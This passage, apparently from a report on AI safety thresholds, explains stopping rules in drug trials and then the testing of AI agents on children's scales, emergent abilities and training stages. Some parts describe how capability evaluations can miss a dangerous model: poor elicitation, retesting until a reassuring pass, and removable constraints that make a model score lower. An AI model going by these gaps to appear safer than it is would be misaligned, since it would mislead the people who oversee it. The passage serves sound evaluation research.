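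Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm worries a family and uses up a questionnaire or an appointment. But some of the children who receive one are developing more slowly than average or live in difficult circumstances, and Lipkin and Macias suggest that they may benefit from closer monitoring and community support. The harm of missing a child depends on when the next test takes place. If all 23 affected children who pass at 15 months are screened again at 18 months, many of them will lose only three months. Without routine screening, Lipkin and Macias report, at least half of children with developmental or behavioural disorders reach kindergarten before anyone detects the problem.

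## Drug trials with stopping rules that change at each interim look

Each time researchers check a drug trial's results before it ends, they run a fresh risk of a false alarm, as a paediatrician does when screening a child at 9, 18 and 30 months. In a trial, a false alarm can put a useless drug on the market. Statisticians have therefore worked out how to change the threshold for stopping the trial from one check to the next while keeping the total risk of a false alarm at a level fixed in advance.

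### More people as the evidence grows

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must give its animal data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to allow the trial or put it on hold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes the phases that follow.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
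| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather safety data and refine the research questions | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits patients | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Monitor safety on the market | – |

Multiplying the shares suggests that 6 or 7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Small early groups limit the number of people a harmful drug can injure, but rare harms seldom appear in them. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once among 50 people who take the drug, and a 78% chance among 1,500. Staged release of an AI model widens access in a similar way.

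The tolerated error rate can also vary by phase. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective and up to a 20% chance of missing an effective one. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* calls the 5% figure arbitrary and recommends choosing it based on the consequences of a mistake. In Phase 2, researchers can accept a false-positive risk of 10% or more, because a positive result leads to another trial rather than a change in medical practice.

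### What a monitoring board does

During a large trial, an outside committee called a data and safety monitoring board examines the accumulating results. SISCER's *Lecture 4* (2023), from a University of Washington course on trial statistics, describes a board of three to nine experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, who typically meet once or twice a year. The study team does not see the results. The board considers whether the treatment is doing harm, whether it is already clearly better than the alternative, and whether the trial still has a realistic chance of finding a benefit. It then makes a recommendation to the sponsor, who almost always accepts it.

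One such interim look came in a trial testing whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their infants. Researchers planned to enrol 636 pairs of mothers and infants. After 363 births with known results, 13 infants in the AZT group had HIV, against 40 in the placebo group. The z-score for this difference, which is the difference divided by its standard error, was 4.03. If AZT had no effect, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.

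Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, advise monitoring boards to treat statistical boundaries as guidelines and to weigh them against everything else they know about the trial. A trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat, for example, had no formal plan for stopping early on evidence of benefit. It ended after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined, because the drug was raising liver enzymes to worrying levels.

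### Why one fixed cut score fails

If a drug has no effect, researchers who look at the data only once, at the end of the trial, and use a z-score of 1.96 in either direction as their cut score have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop the first time the z-score passes 1.96, the chance is 14.2%. With ten looks it is 19.3%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

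Five unrelated tests would have an even higher chance of at least one false positive, 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵). The third look at a trial includes every patient from the first two, so errors at different looks partly coincide. If *s* and *t* are the shares of the planned data available at an earlier and a later look, the correlation between the two z-scores is √(*s*/*t*). Between the first and last of five equally spaced looks, it is √0.2, or about 0.45.

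Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which patients in both groups had a 30% chance of success. At an interim look with 143 patients in each group, there were 29 successes in one group and 45 in the other, a significant difference at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.042). At the end the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.212). Stopping at the interim look would have meant reporting a benefit that did not exist.

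Researchers who check a trial's data repeatedly can offset the added risk of a false positive by using a stricter significance threshold. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that researchers who look ten times can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by testing at the 1.07% level each time. He also urged them to state the number and timing of looks in the trial's protocol.

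### Two boundaries with the same overall error

In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter cut score at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a cut score that starts very high and falls at each later look. The table gives both for five equally spaced looks, in standard errors. The last column gives the chance that a drug with no effect first crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at that look, in either direction, based on software output in *Group Sequential Methods*.

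| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Chance of first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.76% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 1.66% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.44% |

The chances in the last column add up to 5%, apart from rounding. This overall error rate stays fixed even though the cut score changes at every look. Pocock's boundary also has an overall error rate of 5%, but more of it falls at the early looks.

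Whether O'Brien and Fleming's threshold is fixed depends on the quantity one measures. As a z-score, the threshold at look *i* is 4.56/√*i*, so it falls with each look. Multiplying each z-score by the square root of the share of data collected gives a quantity that behaves like a running total of the evidence, and on that scale the threshold is 2.04 at every look. Measured by the size of the apparent benefit, the threshold falls faster than the z-score does, because the standard error is shrinking too. The benefit needed to stop at the first look is five times the benefit needed at the last.

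A z-score of 2.5 at the second look would stop a trial under Pocock's rule but not under O'Brien and Fleming's. A z-score of 2.2 at the end would count as a success only under O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's rule, which Pocock himself recommends against, also makes trials larger because its final cut score is high. In an example from SISCER, researchers need 165 patients per group with no interim looks, 168 with four looks and an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary, and 195 with a Pocock type.

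A simpler rule would keep the cut score at 3 until the last look and then drop it to about 2. But a trial could then fail with a z-score of 2.9 at the fourth look and pass with 2.1 at the fifth, so the board would have rejected the stronger result and accepted the weaker one. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary falls as steeply as a boundary can without this inconsistency.

Researchers can also set a different boundary at each interim look for stopping a trial that seems unlikely to show a benefit. The SHINE trial compared intensive with standard control of blood sugar after a stroke. The researchers planned to consider stopping for futility if the *p*-value was at least 0.949 at the first look, 0.896 at the second, 0.652 at the third and 0.293 at the fourth. The trial stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 of 1,400 patients enrolled. About 21% of patients in each group had done well.

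The choice of stopping boundary can change whether a trial stops early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed trial in myeloma, a blood cancer, as if it had used different stopping rules. Two-thirds of the way through, the trial would narrowly have continued under an O'Brien-Fleming design but would have stopped for lack of promise under a Pocock design.

### Spending the error as the data arrive

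Both original boundaries assume a known number of evenly spaced looks, but boards meet when their members are free and patients enrol at unpredictable rates. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed fixing a function instead of a list of cut scores. Their alpha-spending function gives the share of the permitted error (alpha) that researchers may have used up by any point in the trial. A popular choice, for a 2.5% error in each direction, is

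*α*(*t*) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√*t*)],

where *t* is the share of the planned data collected so far and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. SISCER applies it to a trial that will end after 200 deaths.

1. The board first meets after 58 deaths, so *t* = 0.29. The function allows an error of 0.003% by then, which gives a cut score of 4.00.
2. It meets again after 110 deaths, so *t* = 0.55. The function now allows 0.25% in total. Subtracting what the board has already spent gives a cut score of 2.81.
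3. At 200 deaths the board can spend the rest of the 2.5%, and the cut score is 1.97.

Nobody had to choose 58 or 110 in advance. The dates of the interim looks can change as long as the reason is unrelated to the results. If the board calls an extra meeting because the drug nearly crossed the boundary at the previous look, the calculation no longer guarantees the error rate.

### A stroke trial that stopped at its first look

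Researchers in Brazil tested whether mechanical thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a clot from a blocked artery in the brain, reduces disability after a stroke. They planned to enrol 690 patients and to analyse the results when 25%, 50% and 75% of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. They used a spending function to set one-sided *p*-value boundaries of 0.0125, 0.0161 and 0.0203 for these interim analyses and 0.0248 for the final one.

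At the first look, with results from 174 patients, the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with thrombectomy (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 3.88; *p* = 0.004). This result crossed the stopping boundary, and the investigators ended enrolment on the board's advice. By then 221 patients had joined, and the odds ratio for all of them was 2.28 (1.41 to 3.69).

The confidence interval at the first look corresponds to a z-score of about 2.9, above the trial's stopping boundary of about 2.24. With four equally spaced looks, Pocock's boundary is 2.36 and O'Brien and Fleming's first boundary is 4.05. The researchers would have stopped under Pocock's rule, but under O'Brien and Fleming's they would have kept giving half of new patients ordinary care for months. The near-identical final estimate is weaker confirmation than it seems, because 174 of its 221 patients were already in the first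 analysis.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate benefits?

A stopping boundary limits how often researchers approve a useless drug, but it does not make their estimate of a drug's benefit accurate. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, and each half of a trial gives an independent estimate with a standard error of 10. The researchers stop halfway if the first estimate is above 20, and otherwise report the average of the two halves. About 16% of such trials stop early. The average reported estimate is 25 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients in those trials and 8.6 in the trials that continue.

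Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured how much stopping early exaggerates a treatment's benefit. They compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials that addressed the same 63 questions. They divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the completed ones and found an average ratio of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). At that ratio, a treatment that cuts risk by 20% in completed trials would appear to cut it by 43% in a stopped one. For 39 of the questions, the pooled results of the completed trials showed no significant benefit.

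The exaggeration was greatest when few patients had experienced the outcome being studied, such as death. The ratio was 0.37 in trials with fewer than 200 such events, 0.65 with 200 to 500, and 0.88 with more. After Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the exaggeration. They recommend requiring a large number of events before considering stopping. The Brazilian trial had only 174 patients at its first look, so it had fewer than 200 events at that point, the range where overestimates were largest.

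Other statisticians thought the problem was smaller. Korn and colleagues reviewed cancer trials that had stopped or reported early and found that later follow-up seldom changed the results much. Simulations by Freidlin and Korn showed little exaggeration when the true benefit was large. Goodman added that stopping early does not prove any particular estimate wrong. Bassler and colleagues replied that these studies did not cover treatments with little or no benefit, and that doctors cannot know beforehand whether a treatment is one of these. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) maintained that trials stopped early overestimate benefits on average.

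The size of the exaggeration also depends on which trials the stopped ones are compared with. In the invented example, the trials that continue underestimate the treatment effect, which widens the gap. That can explain just part of the ratio of 0.71, since only 55 of the 424 completed trials reported a stopping rule. But the ratio rose to 0.85 when Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all the trials on each question, including the stopped ones. A true 20% reduction in risk would then appear as 32%.

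### A lower bar for harm

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they assumed this would prevent sudden death. Some thought it unethical to withhold the drugs. The investigators who set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial were so confident that they proposed to test only for benefit. The monitoring board added an equally strict boundary for harm.

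In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. Its members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and they decided to continue the trial whichever group it was. No stopping boundary was in force yet, but the z-score of −3.43 would have crossed the boundary of −3.22 that SISCER calculates for that meeting. By April 1989 the drug group had 35 events and the placebo group 13, and the z-score of −3.22 had crossed a boundary of −2.97. The board then stopped two of the three drugs. Between the two meetings, 16 more patients on the drugs had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest, against 10 on placebo. In the follow-up trial of the remaining drug, the board allowed a 5% error for harm and only 2.5% for benefit, and that trial also ended early because of harm.

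Some researchers plan from the start to require stronger early evidence of benefit than of harm. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other COVID-19 treatments, sets z-score thresholds of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 for benefit at its three interim looks, and 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36 for harm. A z-score of 2.5 at the first look would cross the threshold if the treatment seemed harmful but not if it seemed helpful.

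### How far the comparison with AI holds

In the first section's example, the developer's cut score rose from 24 midway through training to 54 before release, so the developer acted on weaker results early on. O'Brien and Fleming's cut score falls over the course of a trial, so a board needs stronger results early on. The cut scores move in opposite directions because the decisions have different consequences. A board that stops a trial early for benefit stops collecting evidence while it still has little. A developer that acts on an alert usually gathers more evidence or adds safeguards, and the model may improve before the next test.

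The drug also stays the same throughout a trial, so the board can pool results from all patients. A model in training changes between tests. If it solves 40 tasks midway through training and 55 before release, the average of 47.5 describes neither version. Companies such as Anthropic test successive models repeatedly, but the results do not combine into one larger sample as a trial's do.

The mathematics of stopping boundaries also relies on errors that average out over many independent patients, but test tasks are often variations on one another. If 100 intrusion tasks were independent, a score of 40 would have a standard error of 4.9 points. If they came in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in a group, the standard error would be 11.5 points, and the 100 tasks would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding tasks also does not correct for poor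 elicitation. Five tests that each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time for unrelated reasons will all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but if they miss it because the testers never found the right prompt, all five will miss it together 20% of the time.

The costs of error differ as well. Drug researchers usually guard more closely against approving a useless drug than against missing a good one. For a dangerous model, a miss may cost far more than a false alarm. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, a developer should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds

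*F* / (*F* + *M*).

When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that probability is about 5%. Copying Pocock's correction would be a mistake for the developer because it would make misses more likely. Suppose safe models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a dangerous model scores 2.5 higher on average. Raising the cut score from 1.96 to 2.41 would increase the chance that a single test misses the dangerous model from 29% to 47%.

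An extra test prompted by a worrying score is less of a problem for an AI developer than an extra look prompted by a promising result is for a drug trial's monitoring board. The extra test makes a false alarm more likely, but waiting for the scheduled date could leave a dangerous model unexamined. Retesting becomes a problem when the developer keeps only the most reassuring score. If each run has an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, a developer that runs the test three times and accepts a single pass as enough will clear that model 49% of the time.

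## AI agents tested on scales made for children

If a threshold depends on how capable an AI system has become, evaluators need a way to measure that capability. Several research groups have given AI models tests designed for people, and two papers from May 2026 compare the results with ages or stages of human development.

### Telling an agent that it is seven

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten browser tasks based on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard test for ages 6 to 16. Three tasks test language, for example by asking what two things have in common. Three test visual reasoning, two require the agent to repeat or reorder digits and letters, and two are timed exercises with symbols. The agent, a language model that controls a web browser, has to click and type its answers as a child would.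 It starts at an item suited to its assigned age, goes back to easier ones if it fails the first two, and stops after a set number of zero scores in a row.

Each agent took the tests at four assigned ages: 7, 10, 13 and 16. In the baseline condition, the prompt only gave the model an age to act. In the constrained condition, the researchers added limits for each age group. They collected speech and writing by people aged 6 to 17 and measured features such as sentence length and the use of causal words. The language model GPT-5.4 turned these statistics into a profile of each age group's vocabulary, depth of reasoning and typical mistakes. Software then used the profiles to simplify the agent's language, remove some of what it remembered between pages, cap its reasoning and make it easier to mislead with visual illusions.

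The table gives GPT-5.4's results. Totals are shares of the maximum score, and the IQs come from the official norms for children of the assigned age.

| Assigned age | Baseline total | Baseline IQ | Constrained total | Constrained IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.53 | 131 | 0.41 | 121 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 120 | 0.42 | 106 |
| 13 | 0.46 | 102 | 0.49 | 105 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 103 | 0.50 | 101 |

The baseline agent scored highest when it was supposed to be seven. The rank correlation between its age and its total score was −0.40, on a scale where 1 means that the score rises at every step and −1 that it falls at every step. With the constraints, the correlation was 1.00, but the score rose by only 0.09 between ages 7 and 16. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the steps, and four scores in random order would rise at every step once in 24 tries. Shen and colleagues ran no significance tests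 or repeated trials. However, three other proprietary models showed gaps of 0.12 or 0.13 under the constraints, with no drop from one age to the next, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two smaller models with downloadable weights improved by only 0.04 and 0.05.

The ordering shows that the limits work, but it is still weak evidence of anything like development, because the researchers had set tighter limits for the younger ages. The constrained agent also didn't perform like a typical child. An agent that matched children of its assigned age would have an IQ of 100 every time, but this one scored 121 at seven.

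### An average score made of extremes

Against norms for sixteen-year-olds, the baseline agent had a near-average overall IQ of 103, but its separate scores were 137 for language, 167 for short-term memory, 52 for visual reasoning and 68 for speed. Against norms for seven-year-olds, it scored 180 for both language and memory. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one child in 20 million would score that high, so no realistic sample of children could establish what a score of 180 means.

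Two Gemini models had a similar profile, scoring above the norm in language and memory and below it in speed at all four ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's visual reasoning score was slightly above average compared with seven-year-olds, at 108, but fell to 72 compared with sixteen-year-olds because children improve with age and the agent did not. The two smaller models also scored below the norm for sixteen-year-olds in language.

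An age-equivalent score, a modern version of mental age, is useful because it predicts untested abilities. If a child's language is typical of a sixteen-year-old's, a psychologist can guess that the child's visual reasoning is at a similar level. That guess depends on abilities rising together, and for GPT-5.4 it would be wrong by 85 points.

Abilities tend to go together in people. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) points out that someone who is good at reasoning is usually good at holding information in mind. There is some evidence of a similar pattern across AI models, since models trained with more computation tend to do better at many things. But an age-equivalent score also requires abilities to rise in the same proportions as they do in children. An agent could improve at everything and still have a sixteen-year-old's vocabulary and a much younger child's grasp of patterns.

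*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly uneven profile when it compared models with a well-educated adult. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching such an adult's range and level of ability, and divides intelligence into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained. Speed, recall of stored knowledge and long-term memory storage did not improve, and both models scored zero for storage. Storage means retaining something new from one session to the next, so these zeros are consistent with the high memory scores in the children's tests, where the agent only had to repeat digits and letters within a session.

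Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it could not store memories, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. The total also depends on how one combines the scores. Reynolds objects to equal weights and offers an illustrative set that gives reasoning 14% and speed 6%, based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Applying those weights to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57% to 64%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero on storage. Reynolds argues that a system without storage is missing something essential, yet his example lowers the weight of storage from 10% to 7%.

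Using any total score as a safety threshold has a further problem. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or run a cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, could arrive before or after AGI. A developer that waited for a high total score might act too late.

### Whether the same task measures the same ability

Researchers have to adapt human tests before a model can take them, and their choices affect the score. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and cited the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test as an example. In that test, a person is told "right" or "wrong" after sorting each card, and the rule changes without warning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted 83% of cards correctly in an easy version and completed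 six rules. The results may differ because of the version of the test or the model's settings, but either result alone would make the matter look more settled than it is.

Leaving tasks out can matter as much. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested models on the adult Wechsler test but left out the tasks that require drawing or handling objects, so it produced no speed score. For the GPT-5.4 agent acting as a sixteen-year-old, a simple average of the four separate scores is 106, but it rises to 119 when speed is excluded.

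Psychologists call the property they need here measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not interpret a model's score on a human test as a human trait unless they have first established this. In the simple version that they use, the score on an item is

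*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*,

where *ξ* is the underlying ability, *λ* is how strongly the item reflects it, *α* is the item's baseline and *ε* is random error. If *λ* or *α* differs between children and agents, the same score can mean different things.

Suppose children gain one unit of ability a year and score 10 points per unit, so that *λ* = 10 and *α* = 0. If agents find the task easier for a reason unrelated to ability, such as receiving the digits as text, they might have the same *λ* but an *α* of 20. An agent with an ability of 5 would then score 70, the same as a child with an ability of 7, and its age equivalent would be two years too high. A comparison between two agents with the same advantage would still be correct. This is why *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires researchers to show that both the baseline (*α*) and the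 strength of the relationship (*λ*) match across groups before they compare the groups' average scores.

The clearest failures come from personality and attitude questionnaires. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" will usually disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) cites Meyer and colleagues' evaluation of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires. Correlations between oppositely worded items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The models tended to give the same answer regardless of the wording, and this sort of response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation in their answers, compared with 9–16% in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers seemed consistent by the usual measure but did not group into the five traits the questionnaire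 measures in people.

Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding even for people. *GYROval* cites a well-known index of human values that fails the test between countries. But a correlation that changes sign is a much bigger failure than a difference in baselines, and it is hard to see how a score could keep its meaning when that happens.

Questionnaire results provide little evidence about whether a digit or pattern task works equally well for children and agents. Shen and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that their speed scores include delays from the model's servers and the browser software. A faster connection could therefore make an agent appear older.

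### Which population to compare with

The norms for these IQs come from children who took the official Wechsler test, but the agents took new browser tasks that cover similar abilities. Shen and colleagues did not copy the official items, which are protected, and they used the published norms instead of testing children on the browser version. If the new pattern task is harder than the original, an agent will look younger than it should. Giving the browser tasks to a few hundred children at each age would show how large this error is.

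Even good norms for children would only show how an agent compares with children. Norms for agents would need a population of agents, and Sühr and colleagues doubt that anyone can define one yet. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models when they wrote, but many were variants of a few originals. Counting each variant separately would be like norming a children's test on a handful of large families. New models also arrive so quickly that norms for agents would go out of date much faster than norms for people.

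*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing models with a sample of human test-takers in each of ten areas. This gives the scores a clear reference group without assigning the model an age. It also cautions that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so a model that outscores the whole sample may not outperform all people.

### Sentence completion and stages of adult thinking

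The American psychologist Robert Kegan described five stages in how people make sense of their experience. At Stage 1, impulses dominate. At Stage 2, people focus on their own needs, and at Stage 3 on relationships and other people's expectations. At Stage 4, they judge by their own values. At Stage 5, they can weigh several value systems and tolerate contradictions between them. Assessors normally determine a person's stage through an interview of 60 to 90 minutes.

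Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, devised a shorter test that asks respondents to complete 20 sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...". Raters read the answers and assign a stage or a point halfway between two stages. The researchers first tried the test on answers that a model had written while playing people at known stages. Two human raters agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.927. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, gives partial credit for near misses, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

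Raters agreed less when scoring 83 real people. Weighted kappas for pairs of raters ranged from 0.49 to 0.81, and agreement among all three was 0.31 on a measure that gives no credit for near misses. In eight cases, all three raters chose different stages. Ratings also varied with the format. When 69 of the participants had their usual chatbots rate them from past conversations, the average stage was 4.15, compared with 3.67 when human raters read their completed sentences.

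The researchers then had 29 models complete the sentences without playing a character, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers. Newer models generally received higher ratings. The most capable class of models averaged 3.97 and the smaller, faster ones 3.55. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the lowest rating, Stage 2, for one-word answers such as "Disappointed", although the instructions explicitly allowed single words. Its rating may reflect brevity more than reasoning. No human checked these ratings, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model's own style might affect how it interprets other answers.

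Xiao and colleagues treat a rating as a description of how a piece of text is organised, and decline to conclude that models have developmental stages as people do. The evidence supports no stronger reading, because training a model to write longer and more balanced answers could raise its rating without any other change in what it can do.

### Acting an age and reaching a stage

GPT-5.4 was the same model at all four assigned ages, so the differences in its scores reflect its instructions and constraints rather than development. The sentence-completion study came closer to measuring development because it kept the instructions the same and changed the model, but it measured a style of writing.

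The ability to act a given age well could be valuable in a tutor for young children, which has to explain things so that a seven-year-old can follow. Shen and colleagues had such products in mind, but they conclude that current agents mostly imitate the surface of childlike behaviour and keep their adult abilities. A parent or regulator should not assume that a system that uses simple language has only a child's knowledge.

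The constraints lowered GPT-5.4's total at age seven from 0.53 to 0.41, but a user who removed them would immediately recover the difference. The lower score therefore cannot justify weaker safeguards unless the developer can show that the constraints will hold. To find out whether a system has reached a new stage, the developer has to give successive versions the same tests with full elicitation and score each dangerous ability separately.

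## How AI systems change during and after training

If AI systems gained abilities in a regular order and at predictable points, a developer could tie a threshold to each point, much as paediatricians tie milestones to ages. Researchers have looked for this regularity by comparing models of increasing size and by following single models through training, and they have found some, mostly in small models. A system's abilities also keep changing after training ends, which makes it harder to tie thresholds to fixed points.

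### The dispute over emergent abilities

As developers add data, parameters and computation, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly. Some abilities seemed to break this pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no version of GPT-3 did better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and used about eight times as much training computation, later did better than guessing.

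Wei and colleagues concluded that some abilities appear only in larger models and that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller ones. If so, a dangerous ability could appear in a new model even though every earlier model had done no better than guessing on tests for it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

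Suppose a task has *L* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. It completes the whole task with probability *p*^*L*. For a task of 20 steps, a smooth rise in accuracy looks like this:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps correct | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12.2% |
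| 0.95 | 19 | 35.8% |

A tester who counts correct steps sees a rise from 16 to 19 out of 20, while one who counts completed tasks sees the success rate multiply by about 31. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with 0.80 accuracy per step has a 56% chance of failing all 50 tasks it attempts and may seem to have no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, and the sudden jumps in performance between smaller and larger models disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored better than chance. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models just by choosing a harsher score.

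Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, which also appeared in multiple-choice tests with no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. When they scored Google's LaMDA models on the probability given to the correct option, the jumps on those tests disappeared too.

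For a safety threshold, the harsher score, which counts only completed tasks, may still be the relevant one. If an attack fails unless all 20 steps succeed, the danger rises with completed tasks rather than correct steps. Counting correct steps is more useful as an early warning, because that number starts rising while completed tasks are still near zero.

### Chance in what a model learns

Later work suggests that some jumps are real but that where they appear depends partly on chance. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, randomly reset part of its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the versions split into two groups. One stayed near 0% because it had not learned to give a valid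 answer, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so the scoring rule could not have caused it. A model three times as large learned the answer format consistently.

Suppose a small model has a 10% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 50% and a large one 90%. A developer that trains one model of each size, starting with the smallest, has a 45% chance of first seeing the skill in the medium model and a 40.5% chance of first seeing it in the large one. Two developers could therefore disagree about the "threshold size" for the skill, even though the probability of learning it rises steadily with model size. A developer also cannot assume that a retrained model lacks an ability just because an earlier model of the same size lacked it.

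Chance also affects when a model learns a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covered ten training runs of each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run.

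The probability a model gave the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies. For most of the 143,000-step training run, copies were saved every 1,000 steps. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence a prediction. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy to the earlier one, the earlier copy could also do the task.

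A test midway through training can therefore come just before an ability appears. The bell curve in the first section's example would fit such an ability poorly, because the model gains either very little or a lot between tests. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks involve predicting a single word or symbol. Complex abilities that draw on many smaller ones might grow more smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes emergent abilities as hard to predict from smaller models.

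### Stages within a training run

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages of development without deciding in advance which abilities to test. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which describes how much a model's parameters can vary before its loss, or prediction error, rises.

In a model with a single parameter *w*, if the extra loss is *w*², the values of *w* that keep it below a small limit *ε* span a range of 2*ε*^(1/2). If the extra loss is *w*⁴, they span 2*ε*^(1/4), which is wider when *ε* is small. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients. In a model with many parameters, the volume of nearby low-loss settings shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ*, where *λ* is the coefficient. A lower *λ* means a larger volume and, in this sense, a simpler model. The researchers estimated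 *λ* by moving the parameters in random steps near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

They drew a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling, and then checked what the model had learned between boundaries. Their language model had about 3 million parameters and went through five stages:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which word tends to follow another |
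| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use word positions |
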